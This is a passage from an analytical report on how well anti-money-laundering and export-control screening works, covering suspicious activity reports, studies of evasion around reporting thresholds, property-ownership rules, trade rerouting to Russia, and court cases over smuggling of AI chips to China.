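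That survey is better evidence than the numbers FinCEN usually cites. About 1,400 people answered FinCEN's own satisfaction survey, and 91% of them found the data valuable, but people who like a database are more likely to answer questions about it. FinCEN concedes that response rates below 80% may limit the survey's usefulness, and GAO found rates of only 2–10% in the surveys for 2018–2022. The number of searches, 63.9 million in fiscal 2025, is even weaker evidence. Agencies ran 61.4 million of them through their own systems, and IRS-CI alone ran 3.9 million, about 1,400 for each case it opened, so many of these searches must be routine checks.

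Anthony also sees a contradiction between FinCEN's claims that 86% of respondents said they had used the data to open a new investigation or examination and that fewer than 12% of IRS-CI cases began with a filing. Both can be true, since an agent who opens one case in ten because of a SAR would still answer yes to the survey.

### Reports that nobody follows up

The 96% of SARs without an inquiry were not necessarily false alarms. Investigators may have ignored a report for many other reasons, for example because the sum was too small for a federal case, the suspect lived abroad or the local office was short of staff. A report may also become useful years later. Steven D'Antuono of the FBI told a Senate hearing in 2018 that no one could predict which reports would turn out to hold useful information, according to SIFMA's *Senate Banking Committee Hearing on AML Reform* (2018).

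An inquiry also does not prove that the customer was guilty, because an agent may call the bank and conclude that there is nothing to pursue.

According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 through 2023. The argument that any report might be useful one day is hard to test and would justify collecting almost anything. The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports.

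IRS-CI objects that investigators use the small reports. According to the IRS (2026), nearly half of the investigations it opened had a main subject with a cash report under $20,000, and the median amount in the reports it used was about $12,000. But the great majority of all cash reports are for less than $72,880, according to GAO's figures, so most of the reports used would be small even if investigators picked them at random. To show that small reports are worth collecting, IRS-CI would have to compare how often investigators use small and large reports, or count the cases they could not have made without a small one.

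Filing a SAR doesn't stop the money from moving, either, whereas a true match in sanctions screening freezes the property. Reporting on thousands of leaked SARs in 2020 led to the criticism, quoted by PYMNTS, that filing gives banks "a free pass to keep moving the money." That overstates a bank's protection, since regulators can still fine it for a poor program.

### Estimating the offenders that banks miss

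Law enforcement records can give a rough idea of how many offenders banks miss. In fiscal 2025, 79.7% of the investigations IRS-CI opened had a main subject with a SAR on file. About 10% of all the investigations started from a SAR, so these necessarily had one. Among the rest, the share was still about 77%.

This is the closest official figure to a detection rate, and it is surprisingly high. Institutions filed about 18.4 million SARs in the last four fiscal years. If each had named a different American adult, about 7% of adults would have one. By that rough comparison, IRS-CI's suspects are about ten times as likely to have a SAR as adults in general.

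Several things inflate the 77%. A bank that receives a subpoena about a customer may look at the account and then file, so some of the SARs probably followed the investigation. Others may be unrelated to the crime. IRS-CI specializes in crimes that leave financial records, and a launderer whom neither the banks nor the police noticed is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. The comparison group is also too broad, because business owners who handle a lot of cash attract more SARs than other adults, guilty or not.

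The FBI's figures are lower and vary by type of crime. Filings were linked to 47.6% of its active investigations in the program against organized drug trafficking, 38.8% in complex financial crime and 15.1% in international terrorism. These figures include cash reports but may count only one year's filings, so they aren't directly comparable with the IRS-CI figures. The low figure for terrorism makes sense, since an attack can cost little and the payments for it can look ordinary.

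Banks could support a better test using a procedure they already carry out. Under Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, FinCEN regularly sends banks the names of people whom investigators reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering, and the banks have 14 days to report any matching accounts or transactions. In fiscal 2025, the requests named 6,883 subjects and produced 64,259 positive responses, about nine per subject. Each bank with a match could check whether its rules had ever flagged that customer. Combining the results across banks would approximate the detection rate for suspects whom investigators found by other means. FinCEN's review does not include this rate.

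### What banks measure and what they hear back

Banks have long judged their monitoring by quantity. The usual measures, according to the Wolfsberg Group's *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, are the coverage of red flags, the volume of alerts and cases, and the ratio of alerts to suspicious activity reports (SARs). The group, an association of large international banks, sees no reliable evidence that the growing number of SARs has brought a proportionate increase in useful information.

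The group blames the expectations of supervisors for several habits that keep the numbers high:

- Banks add rules to cover more published red flags, even where their own data show that these rules lead to "little to no escalations."
- When a bank replaces its software, the new system has to catch every case that the old one reported, a principle known as "no SAR left behind."
- Staff report activity whenever they can't fully verify that it was legitimate, which protects the bank but is unlikely to help the police.

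The Norwegian test showed that a better model saves the most work when a bank accepts missing some reportable cases, so a bank that must keep 100% of those cases gives up most of the benefit.

The group's members have an obvious interest in doing less, and the statement contains no counts to support its claim about unproductive red flags. But it does make a specific criticism of the published indicators, that they are either theoretical or too general to turn easily into rules. The group wants banks to concentrate on risks they have observed, though a bank may observe only what its rules are written to detect. To partly address this, the group proposes that banks examine SARs that began with tips from staff, to see what the software missed. It also criticizes the usual test for missed cases, in which a bank lowers its thresholds by 10% or so and looks at the extra alerts, because this finds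 only launderers who closely resemble those the rules already catch.

Judging reports by their usefulness would also require feedback, which banks rarely get. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act*, a 2019 audit, found that FinCEN and law enforcement agencies gave some banks feedback on their reports, but not regularly or to many banks. GAO closed its recommendation on feedback after Congress passed new requirements and FinCEN planned an office to handle them. The data needed for feedback were also poor, since a FinCEN study completed in 2020 found that agencies recorded the value of the reports inconsistently or not at all.

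In March 2025, IRS-CI began a program called CI-FIRST to tell banks which reports help its agents. More than a dozen global institutions came to its first executive forum, and hundreds of representatives of banks and agencies attended regional meetings. About 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN, so most will have heard nothing. Those filers can't tell which of their SARs were useful, and the software vendors and banks that train models on past SARs are training them to imitate filing decisions that no investigator has graded.

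### People whom the screens flag by mistake

A wrong match can affect an innocent person for years. The trade publication BankTech reports that Stephen Law, a British philosophy professor, could not receive payments from the United States because a Burmese drug dealer on the sanctions list used the alias "Steven Law." His bank said it couldn't explain why his payments were blocked, and he had to change accounts. Mail from the United States also failed to reach him. A date of birth would have distinguished the two men, but payment messages usually don't include one.

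The US Supreme Court dealt with the same error on a larger scale in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold lenders a service that checked consumers against OFAC's list by first and last name only. A car dealership refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report marked him as a potential match. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried such an alert. The Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to potential creditors had suffered a harm that allowed them to sue in federal court for damages over the inaccurate alerts. In the majority's view, a false alert that stayed on file, as it did for the other 6,332, was not enough.

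A customer who is the subject of a mistaken SAR is in a weaker position than Law or Ramirez, because the bank is not allowed to reveal that the report exists. People can't ask for corrections to reports they don't know about, so there is no count of mistaken SARs to compare with the arrests. Hundreds of agencies can search the records of millions of people, some of whom will be innocent customers whose activity the bank could not fully explain.

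Banks can also close an account, which the customer does notice. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019), a separate report on firms that transfer money for the public, surveyed banks that had such firms as customers. Of the 86 that responded, 40 had closed at least one of these accounts for reasons related to money laundering between 2014 and 2016. A common reason was that the firm had not provided information the bank needed. BIS recommends a similar procedure to exporters, in which an unanswered question justifies a refusal. But closing such an account also hurts the firm's own customers, many of them migrants sending money home, even though nobody asked them for information.

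### Rules that would let banks drop weak alerts

FinCEN's April 2026 proposal focuses on serious failures, which could make it safer for banks to switch off unproductive rules. If a rule had produced thousands of alerts and no useful report, a bank could defend retiring it as a sensible use of staff. Banks should also file fewer purely defensive reports if the risk of a fine for a single missed case falls, as Takáts's model predicts.

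The 2025 guidance on structuring works in the same direction. Structuring made up 18% of alerts in 2017 at the banks that sorted them by category. The guidance spares banks some reports, but unless they change the rule in their software, it will still raise alerts that someone has to review.

Another proposal may have the opposite effect. FinCEN wants to pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected thanks to their information, as the law firm Sidley notes in *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN evaluated 198 tips and imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties. A compliance officer thinking of retiring a rule would have to consider that a colleague could earn a large reward by reporting the decision as negligence. The officer's safest course may still be to keep the rule and close the alerts.

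## Studies of how evaders respond to published rules

A bank that keeps an old rule to be safe may catch nobody with it, because offenders may have learned to avoid it. Theory predicts that they will change whatever is easy to change. Researchers can test this by comparing behavior before and after a rule took effect, or on either side of a threshold. But governments don't assign rules at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. Two teams that studied the same American rule with the same company's data reached opposite conclusions.

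### Deposits just below a line

In 1970 Congress passed the law on reporting large cash transactions. According to *Searching for Smurfs*, criminals were splitting deposits by the mid-1980s to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, and Congress made the practice a crime in 1986. Splitting a deposit avoids a routine cash report but risks a suspicious activity report (SAR).

Economists measure this kind of avoidance by looking for "bunching," an unusual pile-up of cases on the favorable side of a threshold:

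1. Sort the transactions by size into bins, with the threshold at the edge of a bin.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the bins far from the threshold, where nobody has a reason to adjust the amount. Near the threshold, the curve estimates what the bins would hold if nobody reacted to the rule.
3. Add the surplus just below the threshold to the shortfall just above it.
4. Repeat the calculation on thousands of random resamples of the data, to see how far chance alone could move the result.

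For example, the curve might predict 400 deposits of $9,500–10,000 and 350 of $10,000–10,500, while the bank received 520 and 300. The surplus is 120 deposits and the shortfall is 50. They need not match, because a launderer can split one large deposit into several small ones.

A cluster of deposits at or just below the $10,000 reporting threshold can show that people reacted to the rule, but not that their money came from crime. A shopkeeper who splits up honest takings to avoid paperwork breaks the law against structuring but isn't laundering money. A preference for round numbers can also produce a cluster, since deposits of exactly $10,000 don't have to be reported.

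Large cash transactions are also much rarer than small ones. According to GAO, FinCEN calculated that doubling the $10,000 threshold would have removed 65% of the cash reports filed in 2018, so about two-thirds of them were for sums between $10,000 and $20,000. A study that compared the number of deposits on each side of the threshold, without fitting a curve, would find more below it even if nobody knew the rule.

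The Danish study that found no bunching around a bank's secret thresholds first tested its method on artificial data. The method always detected splitting when 0.5% of the transactions were split up. At 0.1%, it did so only in the larger of two data sets, and only in two of three versions of the test. A few dozen split transactions among 50,000 would therefore have gone unnoticed.

The smaller set of real data raises a further doubt, because its estimates ran from about −1% to −3%, the opposite of what splitting would cause. In the simulations, splitting 0.5% of the transactions moved the estimate by only about 1.5 points. If the curve can be wrong by 3 points for reasons other than splitting, an error that large could hide splitting on the simulated scale. The finding is firmer in the larger set of about 250,000 transactions, where all the estimates were within half a point of zero.

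The $10,000 line is a better test of how people react to a published rule, but FinCEN receives cash reports only for transactions above it. A study of whether deposits bunch just below the line would need the banks' own records. SARs give indirect evidence. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), a study of ten years of SARs, found a statistically significant rise in structuring in spring 2020, when the pandemic had closed many businesses that handle cash. Its explanation is that criminals had been mixing their money with those businesses' takings and, after the closures, no longer had a plausible reason for large deposits, so they had to split them.

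If that is right, the reporting threshold was not much of an obstacle before 2020. A launderer with a busy restaurant could let the bank file its cash report and pass the money off as a weekend's takings. The closures pushed the money onto a route that sets off more red flags. But SARs include only what banks noticed and chose to report. Honest customers also changed their habits that spring, and software that compares customers' activity with their own past activity would have raised more alerts about them too.

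*How Strong are AML Regulations in Practice* (Nershi, 2024) applied bunching estimates to transactions from more than 60 cryptocurrency exchanges to study how countries enforced a new rule on customer checks. Levels of suspicious activity varied significantly from country to country. These differences are hard to interpret because people bunch only at thresholds they expect to matter. Heavy bunching might mean that launderers have gathered where enforcement is weak, or that they are being careful where it is strong.

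### Secret buyers of American homes

Banks check the identity of mortgage borrowers, but a shell company can avoid those checks by buying a house without a loan. In January 2016, FinCEN announced Geographic Targeting Orders to close this gap. From March 1, title insurers, which cover buyers against defects in ownership, had to identify the people behind any company that paid more than $1 million for a home in Miami-Dade County, or more than $3 million in Manhattan, without taking out a loan. FinCEN later extended the orders to 22 counties and lowered the threshold to $300,000. It shared the names with law enforcement but did not publish them.

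Early research suggested a very large effect. In a 2018 post on the economics blog ProMarket, Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala compared the weeks before and after the first orders took effect in 17 states and Washington, DC. They estimated that the dollar volume of all-cash purchases by companies fell by 66%, or $45 billion a year. They also found that high-end house prices in the targeted counties grew 4–5% less than expected.

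Purchases also fell significantly in places that the orders did not cover. Hundtofte and Rantala suspected that this was because buyers feared further regulation, but a nationwide fault in the data would produce the same drop.

Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, found such a fault in the earlier study. Both teams used records from Zillow, an online property company. The earlier team identified corporate buyers by a code for buyer type and dropped every purchase where the code was blank. The code was blank for 46% of corporate buyers but for less than 1% of individuals, and blanks became much more common from 2016.

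Suppose companies buy 1,000 homes every week, but from spring 2016 the code is missing for 600 of them. Dropping the records with missing codes leaves 400 purchases a week, an apparent 60% fall, although the market has not changed. Collin and colleagues reproduced the earlier graph using the same method, then extended it to the end of 2019. In the extended graph, purchases returned to their old level while the orders were still in force.

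Whoever compiled the data seems to have added the code afterwards, and it was missing even more often for sellers, who had nothing to disclose. So buyers were probably not leaving it blank to hide.

For their own estimate, Collin and colleagues identified companies by words in the buyer's name, such as "LLC" or "Corp." They compared 18 counties covered by the orders with counties not yet covered. This comparison removes the effect of changes that happened everywhere, which a before-and-after comparison would attribute to the rule.

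| | Hundtofte and Rantala | Collin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How they identified companies | Zillow's buyer code, dropping blanks | Words in the buyer's name |
| Main comparison | Weeks before and after the first orders | Covered counties and those not yet covered |
| Change in all-cash purchases by companies | −66% (dollar volume) | About −4% (number) |
| Change in mortgage purchases by individuals, which the orders did not target | Not part of the estimate | About −6% |

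The later estimate is more credible but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 12%. That rules out a fall of two-thirds, but if 5% of these buyers were criminals and all of them left, the study would probably not have detected the drop.

Buyers did not cluster below any of the five disclosure thresholds either. In the same Zillow data, New York's 1% "mansion tax" on homes sold for $1 million or more causes an obvious pile-up of sales just under $1 million, so buyers and sellers can evidently adjust a price to avoid a tax. Collin and colleagues also found no clear shift toward trusts, which the orders did not cover, or toward loans from banks with poor compliance records.

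They consider two explanations. Either too few criminals were buying homes this way for their departure to show, or the orders did not frighten them. They favor the second, for several reasons:

- Title insurers reported at most 89% of the purchases they should have.
- FinCEN took three years to examine any insurer's compliance, and then examined only one.
- Nobody had to verify that the person named was the true owner.
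- As of 2020, officials knew of no property that the government had seized on the strength of these reports.

Their evidence against the first explanation is weaker. In 37% of the reports, the buyers included someone who was already the subject of a SAR, which they take as a sign that a lot of suspicious money was involved. But as they point out elsewhere, banks may file SARs on the same kind of large transaction, and someone who buys a $3 million apartment through a company is likely to have made a few transfers that caught a bank's attention.

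According to Brookings' *The impact of Treasury's pilot program*, FinCEN's stated purpose was to gather information. The lack of deterrence therefore does not make the orders a failure. If criminals kept buying and some gave their real names, investigators gained records they would otherwise have lacked.

A nationwide version of the rule might have settled some of these questions, but it was in force for only weeks. A federal court in Texas vacated it in March 2026, ruling that FinCEN had exceeded its authority, according to Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule Vacated Nationwide*. The government appealed in May, but the rule has no effect while the appeal is pending, according to Adams and Reese's *Notice of Appeal Filed*.

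### A British rule that changed behavior

Britain introduced a stricter rule after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Foreign companies that own British property must name their beneficial owners in a public register, and those buying property can't obtain legal title until they have registered. *The End of Londongrad?* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) compared purchases by companies from tax havens with those by companies from other foreign countries.

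Purchases from tax havens fell and stayed lower, and the number of properties held through havens fell by about 5% relative to the comparison group. The same team found no effect in the United States using a similar design. Finding one in Britain makes it less likely that their method can't detect such effects.

The fall in purchases persisted when the researchers left out the havens that Russians favor, so the sanctions on Russians that began at the same time don't seem to explain all of it. Purchases from those havens dropped almost at once, while purchases from havens popular with people from other highly corrupt countries fell more slowly.

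The researchers found no sign that buyers had switched to suspicious British companies. But their data cover only British property, so they can't show whether the money went to Dubai or into another asset. Existing owners mostly kept their properties. A significant share of the companies kept their owners off the register, and holdings fell less in the havens where more companies did this.

Collin and colleagues attribute the difference in results between the British and American rules to the British register being public. The threat of losing legal title may matter as much, because a buyer in Britain who doesn't register can't fully own the house, whereas nobody checked the names that American buyers gave. Since the rules differ in both respects, comparing them can't show how much each one matters.

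### Exports to Russia's neighbors

After the invasion, Western governments also restricted exports to Russia. *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) examined what happened to trade, using monthly exports in 5,369 product lines from January 2017 to December 2022, as recorded by the exporting countries. Its authors work at Oxford and at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which invests in the region.

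EU exports to Russia dropped sharply from March 2022, while those to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose. Javorcik, the EBRD's chief economist, told the trade-finance magazine GTR that the new pattern appeared within a few months (*Figures reveal likely Russia sanctions evasion hubs*). All three countries belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods move between them and Russia with few border checks.

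A rise in exports to Kazakhstan can have causes other than diversion. A Kazakh shop that used to buy German appliances from a wholesaler in Moscow may now order them from Germany, and people and firms that left Russia in 2022 may have created new demand in neighboring countries. Detailed product data help distinguish these causes from diversion, because new local demand should raise imports of many kinds of goods, whereas diversion should be concentrated in goods that Russia can no longer buy directly. Re-export records also help. The EBRD noted a sharp rise in exports from Georgia, including goods recorded as re-exports.

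The later version, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov's *The Eurasian Roundabout*, contains stronger evidence. Some goods bound for the three countries had to cross Russia and never arrived. If a truck leaves Germany for Kyrgyzstan and unloads in Russia, German statistics will show an export, but Kyrgyz statistics will show no import. The study found many such missing imports.

Export and import records never match exactly, since countries value and classify goods differently. But those differences existed before the war, so a gap that opens in 2022 suggests that goods stopped on the way. New demand in Kyrgyzstan can't explain the gap, because the goods never reached a Kyrgyz buyer.

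In 2023 the bank described the use of neighboring countries to get around sanctions as "on a limited scale" (Usov, *EBRD analyses trade flows between Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia*). That is probably fair relative to everything the West used to sell to Russia, which would mean that the detours replaced only part of the lost trade. But total trade is a poor guide to the flow of weapons parts, because they can be cheap. The missile-guidance chip that GAO's undercover buyers obtained cost $3,146, and a shipment of such chips would hardly register in the trade statistics of even a small country.

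The rerouting also continued for years. According to a 2026 report summarized in IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting*, shipments of some weapons-related goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025, the third full year after the controls began. Importers bring in Western electronics as civilian goods and then move them across the open border.

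Export controls can reduce how much Russia gets even if they block no trade, because they raise prices. If a factory paid $10 for a chip before the war and now pays $20 through intermediaries, $1 million buys 50,000 chips instead of 100,000. The dollar value of the trade is the same, so a study that looks only at values would make it seem that the controls had failed.

Price mark-ups are therefore useful evidence, but wartime demand can also raise prices, and the average price under one customs code rises if buyers switch to better models. A researcher would have to compare what Russian buyers paid with what buyers elsewhere paid for the same product in the same months. The difference would measure the cost of evasion more directly than a change in trade routes does.

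### Distributors and the Commerce Department's letters

According to the EBRD study, Western exporters did not necessarily know that their goods were going to Russia. In 2024 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the same issue among chipmakers, asking how they screened distributors whose parts had reached Russian weapons. A manufacturer may sell to a reputable distributor that passes every check. The distributor may then sell to a reseller, which sells to a buyer the manufacturer has never heard of, so the suspicious facts appear only in the later sales.

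An industry comment in BIS (2012), a booklet on diversion, says that suspicious buyers who are refused often try other branches of the same company until one accepts the order, and do the same with freight forwarders. BIS advised companies to tell all their branches about a refusal. That stops a buyer from trying other branches, but the buyer can still go to a competitor, much as customers in the shell company experiments could email the next firm on the list.

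BIS can pass warnings between competitors, because it sees reports from many companies as well as trade data and intelligence. *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions*, which BIS (2024) issued in July of that year, describes four ways of doing so:

| Tool | What BIS tells the company | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier-list letter | Names of foreign parties that trade data link to shipments of concern, such as weapons-related goods sent to Russia | Look for red flags and resolve any before shipping |
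| Project Guardian request | To watch for a certain buyer or for inquiries about a certain item | Refuse or suspend the order and contact BIS |
| "Red flag" letter | That an existing customer may have illegally passed on the same type of item | Investigate and resolve the flag before filling another order |
| "Is informed" letter | That specified sales now need a license | Apply for the license |

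BIS treats the second and third tools as notice of a "high probability" of a violation, the phrase the export regulations use to define "knowledge". If a company ships without resolving the flag, BIS will count the warning against it. To clear a customer that BIS has named, the company needs positive information that the customer has stopped diverting goods, and it should keep a record of how it reached that conclusion.

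BIS, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom also drew up the Common High Priority List, 50 categories of items that Russia seeks for its weapons programs, each with a six-digit customs code. BIS urges exporters of these goods to check their customers against the website of the Trade Integrity Project, a British open-source initiative naming firms that have shipped such items to Russia since 2023.

A list of goods is harder to evade than a list of names, because a smuggler can set up a new company quickly but Russia's weapons factories can't easily stop needing particular components. In line with the theory, the priority list relies on something hard to change. But its codes also cover ordinary civilian electronics, so sellers can use the list to decide which orders to examine more closely, though not to determine which of them are illicit.

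The names in the letters are more specific, but they go out of date because a firm appears in trade data only after it has shipped something, and a smuggler can then replace it. The letters have one advantage over public lists. BIS sends them privately, so a named firm may not know that sellers have been warned, though it can still guess after several refusals.

### How fast evaders moved and where they went

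Evaders mostly moved faster than governments. New trade routes to Russia appeared within a few months of the 2022 controls, but BIS began sending supplier-list letters only in March 2024. Congress took 16 years to outlaw structuring.

| Rule | First measurable response | Where the activity went | Did the total fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cash reports (1970) | By the mid-1980s | Smaller deposits; probably also shop takings | Unknown |
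| US property orders (2016) | None | No clear shift | No sign of a fall, though a small one is possible |
| UK property register (2022) | At once for havens that Russians favor, later for others | No clear substitute within Britain | Purchases from havens fell; purchases abroad are unknown |
| Export controls on Russia (2022) | Within a few months | Neighboring countries, or "lost" on the way there | Western goods probably yes; key weapons parts unclear |

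A quick response suggests that the new route was easy to take and that people took the rule seriously. The lack of any response to the US property orders is therefore not reassuring. Buyers who ignored the orders either weren't hiding anything or faced no real risk. If they had faced a real risk, some of them should have kept their purchases below the thresholds, as people do to avoid the mansion tax.

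Changing methods to avoid the rules took much more effort and risk in some cases than in others. Splitting a large cash sum takes more trips to the bank and often more people, and each additional person could talk to the police. Sending goods through Kyrgyzstan takes another importer and another leg of transport. An American home buyer, by contrast, could give a false name with almost no effort or risk.

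Even a large fall in the use of one evasion method is weak evidence that total evasion has fallen. Brookings cites Scottish limited partnerships, which money launderers had abused. When Britain required these partnerships to report their beneficial owners, new registrations fell by more than 70% overnight. The rule plainly deterred people who wanted secrecy, but they could still look for another kind of company, and the email experiments found that anonymous companies were still available.

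## Cases from AI chip sellers and cloud vendors

The United States has required a license to send the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, but many have reached China anyway. Advanced AI chips should suit red-flag screening because they are expensive, few companies make them, and they are of little use without a building with a lot of electricity and cooling, which a smuggler can't easily fake. Court papers from 2025 and 2026 show in unusual detail what sellers, warehouses and shippers could see.

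### The May 2025 red flags

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued on May 13, 2025, adds 11 red flags for these chips to the general list and suggests seven due-diligence steps. The right-hand column below gives examples of honest buyers who would raise each flag.

| Red flag | Honest buyer who would also raise it |
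|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022 | Any company that is new to AI |
| The customer received some before then, and many more since | A growing cloud company |
| The customer has a home address, names no other place of use and wants more chips than one person needs | A startup that has not yet rented space |
| The customer has little or no web presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language | A new company |
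| The installation address is unknown, or the seller can't establish where the customer or its parent has its headquarters | A buyer still choosing a data center |
| The goods go to a business with no need for many chips, such as a freight forwarder or mail center | A buyer whose forwarder filled in the form |
| The customer shares an address, or nearly does, with a party on a restricted list | Another tenant of the same office tower |
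| The end user's address is not its own premises, but a virtual office, for example | A small firm whose staff work remotely |
| The purchaser is in a country for which the chips need a license | Any buyer in that country |
| The data center can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space | A site under construction |
| A cloud company can't confirm that none of its users has its headquarters in China | A cloud company with lawful Chinese customers |

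The two flags about October 2022 are probably the weakest. A customer avoids both only if it was already buying these chips then and has not greatly increased its purchases since. ChatGPT came out a month later and sharply increased demand for chips, so few growing AI companies would avoid both flags. If 90% of diverters and 80% of honest buyers raise at least one, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, which gives the seller almost no help in telling them apart.

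The flag about infrastructure is much better in principle. A server board with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, at 700 watts each, uses 5.6 kilowatts for the chips alone, so 1,000 such servers need 5.6 megawatts. That is about as much as 4,500 American homes use on average, and an electricity company will have a record of the connection. But the flag applies only when a data center "does not or cannot affirm" that it has the capacity. A dishonest data center can affirm this as easily as GAO's undercover buyers signed end-user statements.

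Most of the due-diligence steps are weak because they rely on things the buyer writes or can arrange in advance. A seller should check when the customer incorporated, who owns it and whether its line of business fits the order. It should warn the customer about the license rules and obtain a signed certificate naming the end user and the end use. It should also get a written statement from the data center that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers, and look more closely at data centers of 10 megawatts or more. BIS adds, as a best practice, that suppliers visit the site or use independent auditors. The visits matter most because the other steps depend so heavily on the buyer.

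BIS drew up the list in response to schemes it had already identified, so a match between the list and smuggling from before May 2025 is weak evidence that the flags work. Later cases are a better test.

### A front company in Texas

Of these cases, the Houston prosecutions show the most steps in a single smuggling chain. Alan Hao Hsu and the Texas company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million to pay for the chips was wired from China.

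Much of the rest comes from *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a Commerce Department agent's affidavit supporting the charge against another defendant, Benlin Yuan. The affidavit does not name Hao Global, but describes a Houston company that bought the same chips in the same months. The goods went through warehouses in New York and New Jersey, where visiting "engineers" covered the Nvidia labels with labels for "Sandkyan," a brand that appears not to exist. Each party that handled the goods saw something odd.

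| Who | What they could see |
|---|---|
| A global technology company that sold the chips | A Houston company that bought at least $60 million worth and arranged its own pickup |
| A retailer in Massachusetts | Delivery to a logistics company's warehouse in New Jersey |
| Banks | Large payments from China to a small Texas company |
| The warehouse operator | Orders that gave the weight and size of the pallets but not the contents, and boxes marked "Nvidia" |
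| The shipping company | "Adapters" for a Colorado company, sent on instructions from Hong Kong to a freight facility near Toronto airport |
| The government's export database | The same declarations, with the classification field blank |

The Colorado company's address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it, and agents found no valid bank account or business activity. That fits the BIS flag for an end user without its own premises, and the Toronto facility fits the flag for goods consigned to a freight business. But the sellers saw neither sign, only American buyers and deliveries within the United States, where GAO's agents had found little checking in 2008 and 2009. The May 2025 flags improve on this by explicitly covering domestic customers.

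None of this shows that a seller's checklist exposed the scheme. Fox writes that agents interviewed the warehouse operator's representative on May 10, 2025, and learned that there were pallets in the New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, an undercover agent went there and asked an engineer, in Mandarin, why the labels had to change. The engineer said it was for "export purposes." Agents then removed goods worth more than $30 million. That month they also searched the export database and found that the same shipper's declarations for "adapter" goods went back to March 12.

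The alleged conspirators believed that the undercover agent had stolen the chips, and offered $1 million for their return. Yuan allegedly supplied the people who inspected the chips before the payment. After the Commerce Department told a lawyer that it was holding the goods, the group allegedly worked on a false account of who the customer was, including a document listing several possible supply chains. The group would probably have given a convincing end-user certificate to a seller who asked for one.

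Yuan also seems to have considered how to avoid raising red flags. A cooperating witness said Yuan told staff not to attach the fake labels to another shipment because they would look suspicious. Staff removed the Nvidia labels and did not replace them.

### A real estate company and 400 chips

The case in Tampa, Florida, most closely fits the red flag of an order that doesn't match the buyer's business, such as a bakery ordering lasers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes Janford Realtor, the alleged buyer of the chips, as a company that never completed a real estate deal. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege two partners in Janford received $3.89 million from Chinese accounts and exported 400 Nvidia A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand. Investigators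 stopped a planned shipment of 50 H200s.

Anyone who read the order could see that the buyer's name did not fit the goods. BIS's general guidance had long treated such a mismatch as a red flag, so this one did not depend on the 2025 list. Few estate agents need 400 data-center chips, so the flag should have had a high likelihood ratio. But a seller who asked about the mismatch could still have received a false explanation. The US Department of Justice (2025) quotes an official who describes the conduct alleged in the indictment as "falsifying paperwork, creating fake contracts, and misleading U.S. authorities."

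### The warehouse with 2,107 servers

In the largest case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the head of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The indictment does not name Super Micro, as Scannell of CNN noted, and neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the alleged method:

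1. Liaw and Chang had executives at a company in Southeast Asia order servers, supposedly for its own use. It bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025.
2. The group prepared false records showing that company as the end user, so that Super Micro would approve the sales.
3. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.
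4. The group filled the buyer's warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas, for inspectors to find.

Super Micro's compliance team inspected one of these warehouses in August 2025, three months after BIS recommended site visits. It recorded 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports, but prosecutors allege that the real ones had already gone to China. According to the indictment, one auditor was away from the site, staying with a buyer. That December, before a Commerce Department inspection, a camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

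A visit makes faking more expensive only if the visitors check something expensive to fake. Even at $5,000 each, all 2,107 replicas would have cost about $10.5 million, or 2% of the value of the servers sent to China in those few weeks. Plugging in a few machines chosen at random would have been a far stronger test than counting boxes. If half the servers in a warehouse were replicas, five chosen at random would all be real only about 3% of the time.

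The warehouse was also a reason to ask questions, because AI servers lose value quickly and a buyer normally wants them running. If each of the 2,107 servers held eight 700-watt chips, the chips would have needed nearly 12 megawatts, more than the level at which BIS recommends extra scrutiny. An honest buyer might store servers while builders finish a data center, but it could show the auditors the building.

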